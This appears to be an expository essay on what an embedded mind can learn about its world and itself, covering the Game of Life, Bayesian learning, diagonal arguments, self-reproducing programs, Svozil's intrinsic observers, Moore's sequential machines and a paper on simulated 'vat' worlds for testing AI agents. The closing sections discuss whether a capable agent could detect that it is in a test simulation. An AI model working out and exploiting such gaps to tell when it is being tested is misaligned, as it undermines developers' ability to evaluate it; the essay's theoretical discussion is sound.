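# What a mind inside a world can learn about the world's laws and about itself

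## Four things a mind might want to know, and two tools for asking whether it can

A mind that studies its world is usually part of that world. The mind and its instruments are made of the same stuff as the rest of the world, follow its laws and take up room in it. Computer scientists, logicians, physicists and philosophers have asked how much such a mind can learn about the world and itself, often by studying toy worlds simple enough to prove things about.

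A toy version of the question involves a computer program that runs on an enormous board of squares, which switch on and off by a fixed rule the program hasn't been told. The program is itself part of the board. Its memory is one patch of squares and its sensors are another, and storing a fact changes some squares that might otherwise have stayed the same. Could the program work out the rule? Could it work out that there is a board at all, perhaps one that somebody is running on a computer? The answer depends a good deal on what we want the program to know.

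### The law, the state, the future and the program

The best-known board of this kind is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"* (Gardner, 1970) introduced it to the readers of *Scientific American*. Every square has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. Under the **law** of this world, a live square stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise it dies. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. All the squares change at once, and each such change is one move.

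The **state** is the full condition of the board at one moment, meaning which squares are live. On a board of a thousand squares by a thousand, that is a million yes-or-no facts. A few states have short descriptions ("everything is dead"), but there are 2^1,000,000 states and far fewer short descriptions, so most states can't be described in anything much shorter than the full list. Nothing on the board moves faster than a chess king, one square per step, a limit Conway called the speed of light. A creature on the board can therefore learn only what a distant square was like some time ago.

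Life has no randomness, so its law and current state together determine the **future**. A mind that knows both may still be unable to predict it. When Gardner wrote, Conway had followed the R pentomino, a starting pattern of five live squares, for 460 moves and did not know how it would end, even though he had invented the law and knew the starting state exactly. Later computer runs showed that the pattern settles down after 1,103 moves. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the general problem that an agent might know the true physics and initial conditions of its world and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Life also has a stricter limit, because its patterns can act as a general-purpose computer. No procedure can determine, for every starting pattern and every target pattern, whether the target will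 ever appear.

The fourth thing is the mind's own **program**, the rule by which it computes. The program is stored in the board's squares like everything else, so strictly it is part of the state. It is listed separately because a mind could know its program and almost nothing else. The same program could run on a Life board, on a laptop, or on a board with a different law, so a mind that read all of its own source code would not learn from it which of these it was running on. Life's two-sentence law also doesn't determine which programs have been laid out on the board.

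### Agents outside their worlds and agents inside them

Most of the mathematics of ideal learning concerns a mind in a much easier position. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

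Emmy is inside the world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same kind of parts, and has no controller. What she does next is also a fact about that world.

An agent like Alexei, who stands outside his world and interacts with it only through actions and observations, is a *dualist* (or "Cartesian") agent. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner, is also dualist. An agent like Emmy is an *embedded* agent, as is the program on the board.

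Emmy's most obvious loss is room. To model her world in every detail, she would have to model herself in every detail, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that this self-model would have to be as big as the whole of Emmy. If the mind takes up *n* squares on a board of *N*, it has at most 2^*n* different conditions, while the board has 2^*N*, so it cannot have a different thought for each state of the board. Even a full record of only its own *n* squares would need 2^*n* possible forms, and a record kept on *m* of those squares has only 2^*m*. So *m* has to equal *n*, which means the record is the whole mind and no squares are left for doing anything with it.

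The count rules out a perfect record that works for every state, but it still allows some self-knowledge. A mind can have summaries, and it can know states that happen to be simple. The count doesn't limit knowledge of the law, which takes two sentences to state however large the board is. Whether it limits knowledge of the program is less obvious.

### Learning the law by Bayes' rule

How would a mind on the board go about learning the law? The standard account of ideal learning is Bayesian. The learner begins with a *hypothesis class*, the set of possible worlds to which it gives some probability at the start. For the board, one reasonable class contains every rule under which a square's next condition depends only on whether it is live now and on how many of its eight neighbours are live. There are 2 × 9 = 18 such situations, and a rule has to pick "live" or "dead" for each, which makes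 2^18 = 262,144 rules. Life is one of them. Let the learner give them all the same probability, and then let it watch. After each piece of evidence *e*, it revises its probability for each hypothesis *h* by Bayes' law:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

A hypothesis's new probability is its old probability multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one. Here every rule makes definite predictions, so updating amounts to crossing out the rules that predicted wrongly. When the learner sees a dead square with three live neighbours come alive, it can cross out half the rules. Once it has seen each of the 18 situations, only one rule remains.

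A learner may never see all 18 situations. If its corner of the world contains only a "block", a two-by-two square of live cells that never changes, then only 4 of the 18 ever come up, and 2^14 = 16,384 rules will always fit what it sees equally well. The learner comes to predict its corner perfectly but still can't tell which of those rules is the law.

All of this worked because the true law was on the list. This condition is called *realizability*; game theorists say that the learner's starting beliefs contain a "grain of truth". Suppose the real rule also depends on squares two steps away. In a busy region, the learner is then likely to eventually see something that every rule on its list forbids, and Bayes' law gives zero divided by zero. Adding some randomness to the hypotheses prevents this, but the learner can still go wrong. Suppose a learner watches tosses of a fair coin and considers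 only two hypotheses, "two-thirds heads" and "one-third heads". Each head doubles the odds in favour of "two-thirds heads" and each tail halves them. The surplus of heads over tails wanders arbitrarily far in both directions, so the learner becomes nearly certain of one wrong hypothesis, then nearly certain of the other, and never stops switching. Demski and Garrabrant list this oscillation among the things that can happen without realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities and wrong conclusions about hidden quantities and about what causes what.

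One guarantee does survive. A learner's loss is one bit for every halving of the probability it gave to what then happened. A Bayesian learner's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis *h* in its class by at most log₂(1/π(*h*)), where π(*h*) is the probability *h* had at the start. For the 262,144 rules this comes to 18 bits, one for each situation in which the learner had to guess at even odds. If the truth is in the class, the learner's excess loss over the truth stays finite however long it observes, so it can't keep making errors of any fixed size forever, and its predictions must converge on the right ones. If the truth is not in the class, the bound still holds, but only relative to the best of the false hypotheses.

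For an embedded learner, realizability is a fairly weak assumption about the law, because laws can be short, but a strong one about the whole world, including its state, because the mind cannot hold most of the candidates. In some worlds the assumption contradicts itself. MIRI gives the example of someone who has to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, when the construction team will see the map and deliberately build a different route. No map can then be accurate, however carefully the surveyor works.

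### The diagonal argument

Logicians have a general method for producing such roads. Suppose somebody offers a predictor *P*. Feed *P* the text of any program that ends by printing 0 or 1, and *P* is supposed to print, in a finite time, the digit that the program will print. Now write a program *C* (for "contrary") which does the following:

1. obtain the text of *C*;
2. run *P* on that text;
3. print whichever digit *P* did not print.

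If *P* prints 0 for *C*, then *C* prints 1, and if *P* prints 1, then *C* prints 0, so *P* is wrong about *C* either way. The argument doesn't depend on how *P* works, so a more sophisticated *P* would also fail. *P* can avoid a false answer only by running forever without giving one, in which case *C* also runs forever and there is still no prediction.

This is a *diagonal argument*. The name comes from a table that lists programs down the side and program texts along the top, where each entry is what that program prints when given that text. If you go down the diagonal and flip every entry, the result differs from every row in at least one place. Turing (1936) has a section on the "diagonal process" in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. His paper dealt with whether a machine at some point stops producing new binary digits. Textbooks often credit it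 with the halting problem, the related question of whether a given program ever stops, which Paulson (2022) corrects in *On Turing machines*. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey claimed in a 1965 letter that Turing had told him of a proof for halting itself.

The trick works for more than single digits. *Recursion Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2025), a set of university lecture notes, uses it to prove Rice's theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if some programs have a certain property of what programs accept and reject, and others lack it, no procedure can always tell from a program's text whether the program has that property. If such a procedure existed, we could write a program that runs it on the program's own text. The program would then imitate one that lacks the property if the verdict is "has it", and one that has the property if the verdict is "lacks it". The procedure would therefore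 be wrong about at least this program.

This argument limits a mind's ability to predict itself less than it may seem at first. For each predictor *P*, it constructs a program *C* that *P* fails to predict, but *P* may be right about a great many other programs. *P* could even be right about *C* if *C* had no way of consulting it. As Demski and Garrabrant remark, an accurate predictor has to withhold its prediction from someone who has resolved to do the opposite of whatever they hear. An onlooker can also find out what *C* does by running it for long enough. If *P* needs a million steps to give its answer about *C*, then *C* takes a little over a million. The argument does rule out a correct prediction that *C* can read before it acts.

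A mind that forecasts its own behaviour is in an awkward spot here because the forecaster and the actor share a head. Still, the actor has to be contrary for the forecast to fail. Someone who predicts that they will have breakfast, and then has breakfast, is in no logical difficulty. So some self-predictions must fail, for some minds, and it takes further argument to say which. (David Wolpert's theorems extend this kind of reasoning to physical devices that observe or predict.)

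### Programs that have their own text

There was something suspicious about step 1. How does *C* obtain its own text? Storing it looks hopeless: a program that contained its whole text inside quotation marks would have to contain the quotation as well, and a quotation of the quotation, and so on forever. And yet this two-line program in the language Python prints exactly itself:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
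print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name *s*. The second line prints the template with a quoted copy of itself in place of the marker %r. (The \n becomes a line break, and %% becomes a single %.) The program avoids an infinite regress because it uses the same text twice, first as the template and then as the text that fills it in.

Hadzilacos gives the general recipe for Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Write ⟨*M*⟩ for the text of a machine *M*. The recipe needs two parts:

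- *B* takes any text ⟨*M*⟩ and writes out the text of the two-stage machine "write ⟨*M*⟩, then run *M* on it".
- *A* ignores its input and writes ⟨*B*⟩.

When the machine runs *A* and then *B*, *A* writes ⟨*B*⟩. *B* then applies its usual rule to ⟨*B*⟩ and writes the text of "write ⟨*B*⟩, then run *B* on it". Since *A* is the program that writes ⟨*B*⟩, this output is the text of "*A*, then *B*", which is the entire machine.

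Printing is only the start. The *recursion theorem*, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, covers every other use a program might make of its text. Take any program *T* with two inputs, a program text and some data *x*. Then there is a program *R* such that, for every *x*,

*R*(*x*) = *T*(⟨*R*⟩, *x*)

So for any computation that someone can run on a program's text from outside, there is a program that runs it on its own text. A program can measure its own length, simulate itself on another input, or pass its text to a predictor. Hadzilacos advises programmers to imagine that they have an extra instruction, GetSelf, and to use it freely. This completes step 1. Moschovakis (2010) reports in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that Kleene stated and proved the result in the last two lines of a section of a short note, and that he said he just "fiddled around" when students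 later asked how he had found it.

Surprisingly, a program can obtain a complete description of itself despite the size argument. A self-printing program carries part of its text as data, computes the rest, and writes the result onto blank tape, so it needs spare room as large as its text. It writes out the program but not the running state of the machine, which changes with every symbol written. Demski and Garrabrant are right that a full, up-to-the-moment model of Emmy would be as big as Emmy, but this doesn't rule out Emmy having a complete copy of its own source code. Similarly, in 2013 Dave Greene built a pattern in the Game of Life that constructs a complete copy of itself, including its instruction tape.

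A program can have its own full text without being able to learn everything that is true of it. *C* has its full text and uses it to make *P* fail. Hadzilacos proves a stranger limit, which concerns length. Call a program minimal if no shorter program accepts the same inputs, and suppose some procedure could list all the minimal programs. A program *R* could then obtain its own text, go down the list until it reaches a program longer than itself, and run that program on its input. *R* would accept the same inputs as the longer program, so the longer program could not be minimal, and the procedure cannot exist. The same proof rules out listing any infinite set of minimal programs, so a sound procedure can certify at most finitely many programs as minimal. A mind could therefore have its own complete, correct program in front of it and be unable to establish that no shorter program would do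 the same.

Somebody wrote the two-line Python program so that it would output its own text; the program did not discover anything about itself. Kleene's theorem is about which programs exist. It does not guarantee that a mind that finds itself running on a board, with whatever program it happens to have, can find the squares that hold its program, or read them once it has found them.

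## Creatures in a cellular automaton who build their own clocks

A creature on a board of squares has to build its measuring instruments out of the board. Its rulers are patterns of squares, so it can't hold one against the grid, and its clocks are patterns that repeat. Before it can look for the board's law, it needs a way to tell how far apart two events are and whether they happened at the same time. How much of the board's structure would its measurements reveal?

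*Time generated by intrinsic observers* (Svozil, 2009) works this out for a very small world. Karl Svozil is a theoretical physicist in Vienna, and the paper first appeared in a conference volume in 1996. An *extrinsic* observer watches a system from outside without changing it, as we do when we watch a Life pattern on a screen. An *intrinsic* observer is part of the system and can use only procedures that the system supports. The distinction is close to the one between a dualist and an embedded agent, except that Alexei, the dualist, also presses buttons, while the extrinsic observer only watches.

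Around 1755 the physicist Roger Boscovich argued that if every distance in the universe shrank in the same proportion, and we shrank too, our impressions would not change. The same would be true if everything rotated at once, or if we shared any other motion with the universe. Svozil's *Computational universes* credits Boscovich with this remark. It also credits Tommaso Toffoli, who discussed the observer's role in uniform systems in 1978, and Otto Rössler, who wrote about "endophysics" (physics from within) in 1987. Svozil recalls being almost shocked in 1992 by how similar his and Rössler's thoughts were, though Rössler was mostly interested in the interface between the observer and the thing observed, while Svozil wanted worked examples.

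Boscovich's argument covers only changes that affect everything alike. If a motion alters some things but not others, someone inside the world could notice the motion by comparing them.

### A clock made of two mirrors and a ray

Svozil's world is a single row of cells. Each cell is blank or holds a mirror, a digit, or a ray travelling left or right. Its content at each step depends on its own content and that of its neighbours at the previous step. A ray moves one cell per step, and nothing moves faster.

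The creatures build a clock by placing two mirrors in the row with three blank cells between them, and a digit just beyond the right-hand mirror. A ray bounces back and forth between the mirrors. When it hits the right-hand mirror, that mirror turns into a special symbol for one step, which makes the digit go up by one (after 9 it returns to 0). The clock therefore ticks once every six steps. The creatures see only the digits, so if the computer running the automaton paused for a year between two steps, every clock would pause with it and they wouldn't notice.

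Two clocks at different places, *A* and *B*, also have to agree with each other. The creatures use the procedure that Einstein proposed for light in 1905. They send a ray from *A* when the clock there reads *t*_A. It bounces off *B* when the clock there reads *t*_B, and it gets back to *A* at *t*_A′. The two clocks are synchronised if

*t*_B − *t*_A = *t*_A′ − *t*_B

In words, the ray must take as long to go out as to come back. The creatures can't check this independently with rays alone, because timing a one-way trip requires two clocks that are already synchronised, so they adopt it as a convention. They also define the distance between *A* and *B* as half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of a ray.

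### Clocks that move one cell every three steps

Now both mirrors drift to the right, one cell every three steps, and the creatures move with them. The far mirror moves away from the outgoing ray, and the near mirror moves toward the returning one. In Svozil's example, the clocks start out synchronised by the standards of the grid. The ray leaves *A* at time 1, reaches *B* at time 4 and is back at *A* at time 5. It took 3 steps to go out and 1 to return, so by the creatures' rule the clocks are not synchronised. They put the first clock forward by one. The times become 2, 4 and 6, and since 4 − 2 = 6 − 4, the creatures now consider the clocks synchronised, although someone looking at the whole row from outside would say the change had put them out of step.

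A larger example makes the pattern easier to see, if we ignore the graininess of the cells and treat the motion as smooth. Let the mirrors be 8 cells apart and moving at the same speed, and let a ray leave *A* at step 0 from cell 0. It catches *B* at step 12, when *B* has reached cell 12, and it meets *A* again at step 18, when *A* has reached cell 6. The creatures halve the round trip and conclude that the ray bounced when *A*'s clock read 9. At step 9, *A* was at cell 3. So they count two events as simultaneous that are really, by the grid's reckoning, nine cells and three steps apart. In general, creatures moving at speed *v* call two events simultaneous whenever *t* − *vx* is the same for both, where *t* is the step and *x* the cell. (Here, 9 − 3/3 and 12 − 12/3 both come to 8.)

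If we carry this through for positions as well as times, and take the speed of a ray as 1, Svozil's formulas for the moving creatures' time and position are

*t̄* = (*t* − *vx*) / √(1 − *v*²)

*x̄* = (*x* − *vt*) / √(1 − *v*²)

These are the Lorentz transformations, which special relativity uses to convert one observer's times and positions into another's, with rays in place of light. They hold only approximately on a grid. For smooth motion at a third of the ray's speed, the outward trip takes twice as long as the return, as in the example with 12 and 6. In Svozil's small example it takes three times as long, because the mirrors move in noticeable jumps over so few cells.

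### Which part is convention

The formulas came from a decision to treat the ray's speed as the same for everybody, plus the assumption that steady motion still looks steady in the new coordinates. The rest of the automaton's rule played no part, and Svozil is careful not to claim that relativity has emerged from a row of cells. In worlds with at least two dimensions of space, a theorem due to Alexandrov even shows that any one-to-one change of coordinates that keeps one signal speed fixed must be a Lorentz transformation, apart from a change of scale and a shift of origin. Svozil remarks that this applies equally to observers in the real universe, in an automaton or in a plum pudding. The creatures therefore can't work out the grid's rule from their coordinates, just as a learner who sees only a block in the Game of Life can't work out the game's rule.

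The relativity principle, which holds that the laws of physics have the same form for all observers in steady motion, is not a convention. Creatures may use any coordinates they like, but they can't decide by agreement that mirrors, digits and everything else in their world will obey equally simple laws in every coordinate system. Svozil says that the automaton's physics need not satisfy the principle.

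The square root in the formulas shows how it could fail. Winkler, in *The Normalization Problem of Special Relativity*, points out that the convention about signal speed leaves a scale factor open, because it doesn't settle how long the moving observers' unit of length should be. Call the factor *N* for converting from resting to moving coordinates and *N*′ for converting back. All that follows from the convention is

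*N* × *N*′ = 1 / (1 − *v*²)

The Lorentz formulas require *N* and *N*′ to be equal. Two groups of observers can arrange this by agreement, if they adjust their measuring sticks until each group gets the same length for the other's stick. Or they can build two identical sticks, set one moving, and see what happens to it, in which case the stick's physical behavior determines the value of *N*.

Suppose the creatures use the second method with two clocks, each 8 cells long. The moving clock's mirrors stay 8 cells apart, since nothing in Svozil's set-up would push them closer together. Each group calls its own clock 8 units long. The resting group measures the moving clock and also gets 8. The moving group, which has a different idea of "at the same time", measures the resting clock and gets 8 × 8/9, or about 7.1. If the relativity principle held, both groups would get the same answer. By comparing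 results, the creatures could work out who is at rest on the grid, and so that their world has a preferred state of rest. The difference would disappear only if the moving clock shrank to about 7.5 cells. Each group would then measure the other's clock at about 7.5 units.

Some automata might hide it. Svozil cites Edward Fredkin for the argument that an automaton can run any computable world, including one with a fully relativistic physics. So if creatures find no preferred state of rest, they can't conclude that there is no grid. If they do find one, they have learned something about their world that no choice of coordinates can remove. (Some physicists have looked for signs of a lattice in our own world.)

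### Creatures who know the world by sound

Svozil takes his other example from the mathematician John Casti, who described it to him in 1995. Casti imagined carbon-based creatures much like us, but with no organ that responds to light or any other part of the electromagnetic spectrum. They know their world mainly by sound. Casti suggested that they would regard the speed of sound as a fundamental barrier, and that there may be beings "out there" who find our light barrier as unimpressive as we find the sound barrier.

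*Sound clocks and sonic relativity* (Todd and Menicucci, 2016) works through a case in which observers would arrive at a relativity of sound. The observers travel through a still medium with a chain of clocks, each of which ticks when a sound pulse returns from the end of an arm set at right angles to the motion. To space the clocks, they adjust the distance between neighbours until an echo along the chain returns at the same time as the echo from the arm. On a moving chain, this procedure shortens the spacing by the factor √(1 − *v*²), where *v* is the chain's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. At 87% of the speed of sound, the spacing is half what it should be. Observers on a moving chain and on a resting one each find that the other's clocks run slow and are too close together, exactly as in special relativity. Only the resting observers are right. The moving observers are comparing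 readings that their badly synchronised clocks took at different moments.

The illusion depends on the observers using only sound. With an interferometer (an instrument that compares travel times along two arms) made of some other material, they could detect their motion through the medium and reset their clocks, and the relativistic effects would disappear. Bilson-Thompson, Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Tachyonic media in analogue models of special relativity*, distinguish three kinds of observer. Observers made of ordinary matter, with ordinary rigid rulers, can detect the medium by rotating their apparatus. Observers who use sound to set the scale of their rulers can't. Neither can observers who, like their rulers, consist of vibrations in the medium, because their rulers shrink by the amount needed to hide their motion.

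This is a problem for Casti's version of the story. His creatures are carbon-based, so electromagnetic forces hold their bodies and rulers together even though they can't see light. A creature moving through still air could use a good mechanical clock to time echoes along a stiff rod, and the times would differ depending on the rod's direction. Liberati, Sonego and Visser (2001) argue more generally in *Faster-than-c signals, special relativity, and causality* that if observers first choose their clocks and rods, and then find the same round-trip speed for a signal in every direction and every state of motion, they have found a law of nature. Svozil, in *Relativizing relativity*, is more inclined to call even the round-trip speed of light a convention, since the clocks and rods in any experiment depend on the same signals. His view seems wrong for creatures who have a rod that doesn't depend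 on sound, though it is fair for those who make all their instruments out of sound. The argument for a sound-based relativity works best for beings who are themselves made entirely of sound.

### What happens when they discover light

Svozil supposes that the sound creatures discover sonoluminescence, the light that sound can produce in a liquid. He expects them to deny the result at first and then face a crisis, because their physics appears to allow messages into the past.

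The moving mirrors from before show why, if the rays stand for sound and a flash of light crosses the gap almost instantly. The creatures set *B*'s clock to read 9 when the sound bounced at step 12, so *B*'s clock is 3 behind *A*'s. A flash that leaves *A* at 20 on *A*'s clock will reach *B* at 17 on *B*'s clock, so by their reckoning it arrives before it leaves. If light behaved the same way in both directions, as sound does for them, a reply sent from *B* at 17 would also arrive 3 earlier, reaching *A* at 14. A creature could then play the role of the contrary program in the diagonal argument by resolving to send a flash at 20 only if no reply had come at 14.

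The reply actually gets home at 20 or slightly later. On the way back, the flash goes from the slow clock to the fast one and seems to take 3 steps longer than it should, which cancels the gain. More generally, Liberati and colleagues say that faster signals cause no paradox as long as they always travel forward in time in at least one frame of reference. The creatures went wrong by assuming that light would obey the relativity principle in coordinates built from sound.

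Svozil also suggests that the creatures could keep their old physics by arguing that they can't carry out the paradoxical procedure with the means that physics describes. This is true while they have only sound, but less helpful once they can produce light. His other answer is to redefine time and distance using light. Sound is a coordinated motion of atoms, which electromagnetic forces govern, and in light-based coordinates every message arrives after it was sent.

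The discovery doesn't force them to do this. Creatures who synchronise by sound will find that light takes different times in opposite directions, except in the frame at rest in the air. We would say that they have detected the air. Bilson-Thompson and colleagues argue that they could equally insist that sound needs no medium and that light travels through its own medium, which is at rest in that frame, and still predict every experiment correctly. But the equations for anything faster than sound would become cumbersome, with imaginary masses and momenta, and Maxwell's equations for light would lose the simple form that they have in light-based coordinates. Once light matters to the creatures, simpler equations are a reason to make the change.

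A Bayesian among the sound creatures would have a harder time if all its hypotheses forbade signals faster than sound. Realizability would have failed, and after the first flash the creature would have to add hypotheses it had never considered. Its old law would still be correct for clocks and rulers that work by sound, and its earlier measurements would still be accurate records of what those instruments showed. But it would have to give up the belief that the instruments had shown the structure of space and time. The same could happen again if it found a signal faster than light.

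## A mind facing a sealed machine, and a mind in a vat

The sound creatures could improve their physics because they came across a new kind of signal, but other observers may never get one. If a mind can only press one of a few buttons and observe a small display, how much could it work out about the mechanism behind them?

The mathematician Edward Moore took up this question in 1956, in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* ("Gedanken" is German for "thought"). A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Fixed tables determine what its display shows and which state follows each button press. The experimenter may press buttons for as long as she likes but may not open the box. Even if she has the tables, she doesn't know which state the machine was in when she started.

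According to Svozil, Moore's puzzle came from quantum mechanics, where precisely measuring either a particle's position or its momentum spoils the chance of measuring the other. Physicists call this complementarity. Moore showed that a deterministic machine with a few states can have something like it.

### One press

Svozil gives arguably the simplest example. The machine has three states and three buttons, each numbered 1 to 3. Pressing button *i* outputs 1 if the machine is in state *i*, and 0 otherwise. In both cases the machine then moves to state *i*.

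Suppose the machine is in state 3 and the experimenter presses button 1. The output is 0, so she knows that the machine started in state 2 or 3. But the machine is now in state 1, as it would be if it had started in 2. Pressing button 2 next would output 0 in either case, and no later press could show her which state it started in. If she had pressed button 2 first, she would have found out whether the machine started in state 2, but if it hadn't, she could never have found out whether it started in 1 or 3.

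If the three starting states are equally likely, her best guess after one button press can be right two times in three, and no number of further presses would improve those odds.

She could tell any two of the states apart if she knew that the machine had started in one of them. For example, pressing button 1 would distinguish state 1 from state 2. Moore proved that there are machines like this, where some experiment can distinguish each pair of states, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. His own example had four states and two buttons. Whichever button the experimenter pressed first, two of the possible starting states merged.

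The experimenter still knows the machine's law, and after one press she also knows its present state, so she can predict every future output without error. She cannot learn only the machine's past. Moore proved more generally that if a machine has *n* states and any two of them can be told apart, then some experiment of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 presses reveals the state the machine ends up in. For three states the formula gives three presses, though here one is enough.

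She could also work out the starting state if she had two identical machines in that state, by pressing button 1 on one and button 2 on the other. But Svozil points out that an observer who is part of a universe has only one copy of it. Running the experiment backwards wouldn't help. If the laws of her world were reversible, she could in principle restore the machine to its original state, but only by giving up all the information she had gathered.

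The questions she can and cannot settle together have the same logical pattern as measurements of an electron's spin along three directions. The likeness is limited because the machine is always in a definite state, and Svozil notes that finite machines can't reproduce everything in quantum mechanics. He also calls complementarity a generic property of all computational universes, because any universal computer can simulate machines like these. This seems a little strong, since his argument shows that creatures on a Life board could run into such a machine, but not that they would find the rest of their world works the same way.

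### Machines that no experiment can tell apart

Without the tables, the experimenter has to learn the law of the box as well. Somebody hands her a second box with six states, each a number from 1 to 3 together with a colour, red or green. The numbers work as before. The colour flips at every press, and no output depends on it. So the second box gives the same outputs as the first for every sequence of presses, provided that both start with the same number. From outside, she can't discover that the second box has twice as many states or a colour that keeps changing.

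The standard way to deal with such extras in a deterministic machine is to merge all the states that no experiment can distinguish. If we merge red 1 with green 1, and so on, we get back the three-state machine, which is the most she could hope to learn.

She can't be certain even of that after a finite number of presses. A third box might count its presses, behave like the first box for a million of them, and then output only zeros. This is the ordinary problem of induction, and a Bayesian learner can handle it by giving a low probability to boxes that change their behaviour after a million presses. If she keeps pressing, she will eventually find out whether she has such a box. The six-state box poses a different problem, because no amount of data would give her evidence about whether the colours are there.

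### Building a world for an agent to live in

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, consider the same situation from the point of view of the person who builds the box. They imagine a developer who wants to test an AI agent in an artificial world before releasing it, but can't simulate a planet in full detail. It is enough to reproduce the agent's **interface**, which gives the probability of every possible sequence of outcomes for each sequence of actions the agent could take. They assume that outcomes may depend on past and present actions, but not on future ones.

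A **world model** is a hidden process that could be producing the interface. It has a state at each moment, which together with the present action fixes the odds of the present outcome. Later actions can't change earlier states. A **transducer** is a world model that someone can run one step at a time, because the odds for its next state depend only on the present state, the action and the outcome. It consists of a set of memory states, a starting probability *p*(*s*₀) for each state, and a rule κ(*y*, *s*′ | *a*, *s*), which is the probability that action *a* in state *s* gives outcome *y* and leaves the transducer in state *s*′. The probability of a whole run, for a given sequence of actions, is

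*p*(*s*₀) × κ(*y*₀, *s*₁ | *a*₀, *s*₀) × κ(*y*₁, *s*₂ | *a*₁, *s*₁) × …

and if we add this up over all the possible sequences of hidden states, we get the interface. The three-button machine is the special case in which κ is always 0 or 1.

Very different transducers can have the same interface. In one guessing game, the agent calls heads or tails and then learns whether it was right. In one version, somebody tosses a fair coin and covers it with a cup before the agent calls. In the other, they toss it after the call. Either way, the agent is right half the time, whatever its strategy, and it can learn nothing about later rounds from earlier ones. The first version needs two memory states, one for each face of the covered coin, while the second needs only one. The versions also differ in whether a right answer already existed when the agent called, which most people would consider a plain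 matter of fact.

Merging doesn't turn the first version into the second. Rosas and colleagues merge states by *bisimulation*, which groups two states if, under every action, they give the same odds for the next outcome and for moving to each group. The states "heads under the cup" and "tails under the cup" give opposite outcomes when the agent calls heads, so they stay separate. So in worlds that involve chance, merging can fail to reach the smallest model, and Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that builds it directly.

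### What the agent can keep track of

One world model, the **ε-transducer** (epsilon-transducer), has a special status for the agent. It is built from a model that stores everything that has happened so far. Every interface has a model like this, which Rosas and colleagues compare to Funes, the Borges character who can't forget anything. The ε-transducer groups together histories that give the same odds for all future outcomes, whatever the agent does next, and these groups are its states.

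For the three-button machine, with all starting states equally likely, every history that ends with button 2 goes into one group, since the machine is then in state 2 regardless of what happened before. There are four groups, one for each button the experimenter might have pressed last and one for the time before she pressed anything. For the guessing game there is only one group, because no history helps predict the next round.

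Rosas and colleagues prove that the ε-transducer is the smallest *predictive* model, meaning the smallest whose states carry no information about the future beyond what the past already supplies. An agent has only its past to predict from, so if it predicts as well as possible and drops every distinction that doesn't affect its predictions, it will end up with exactly the ε-transducer's states. In this sense the ε-transducer marks the limit of what any agent can learn through the interface, and the face of the coin under the cup is beyond that limit.

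The ε-transducer can be much larger than the world it describes. Take a box with one button, a lamp, and a hidden switch that is either idle or loaded. When the switch is idle, a press leaves the lamp dark, and there is an even chance that the switch becomes loaded. When it is loaded, there is an even chance that the lamp flashes and the switch goes back to idle; otherwise the lamp stays dark and the switch stays loaded. The box has only two states. After a flash, the agent knows that the switch is idle. If *n* dark presses have followed the flash, Bayes' law gives

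P(loaded) = *n* / (*n* + 1)

The chance of a flash on the next press is half of this: 0 right after a flash, then 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, always closer to 1/2 and never the same twice. A perfect predictor has to keep counting dark presses for as long as they continue, so it needs unlimited memory to deal with a two-state box. (Not much is lost in practice if it stops at 100, when the chance is already 0.495.)

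The person who builds the vat therefore has to decide what the vat is for. The two-state version of the lamp box uses few computing resources. The ε-transducer takes more memory, but it shows what the agent could know at each point, which helps a developer find out how the agent represents its world.

A developer who cares only about saving memory can sometimes save more with *generalised* transducers, which allow negative "probabilities" for hidden states. One state might have a probability of 1.2 and another −0.2. These still add up to one, and the probabilities of what the agent observes remain ordinary. Rosas and colleagues report that a developer can always reduce such a model to the minimum number of states, with practical algorithms. But the hidden states no longer make sense as a sequence of events, since nothing can happen −20% of the time, so the developer can't sample a possible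 history of the world and read through it. Rosas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, in which the developer may learn very little from the inner workings of the vat that uses the least memory.

Rosas and colleagues define *retrodictive* beliefs, which use later evidence to infer earlier states, for developers who want to work backwards from a bad outcome to what led to it. The three-button machine shows that these beliefs can reveal little about the past. After the experimenter presses button 1 and sees an output of 0, she is certain about the present state, but her belief about the starting state will stay at even odds between 2 and 3 forever.

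### Could a clever enough agent notice?

Rosas and colleagues say that it should be possible in principle to build a compressed world that an agent can't distinguish from a full simulation, however smart or powerful the agent is. This is easy to prove if the two interfaces are exactly the same. The agent's strategy gives the probability of each action given what has happened so far, and the interface gives the probability of each outcome. The probability of a complete history is the product of these probabilities, so two worlds with the same interface give every history the same probability, whatever the strategy. If the agent finally announces "vat" or "no vat", it is equally likely to say "vat" in both worlds. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because no strategy is better than any other at telling the two worlds apart.

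The agent may still have an opinion on the matter. Its evidence leaves its probability of being in a vat where it was at the start, and there may be reasons to start high or low. (The simulation argument, which belongs with the physicists' question of whether our universe is computed, tries to supply one.)

Exact equivalence is demanding because the vat has to get the odds right for every sequence of actions, including those nobody expects. Rosas and colleagues suggest that the designers of a simple robot can leave out quantum effects because the robot is "fundamentally classical". That is reasonable for a robot that vacuums floors, but a robot with hands and a workshop could build a photon detector, and then quantum effects would be part of its interface. A more intelligent robot is more likely to think of building one, so intelligence does matter when the vat is incomplete.

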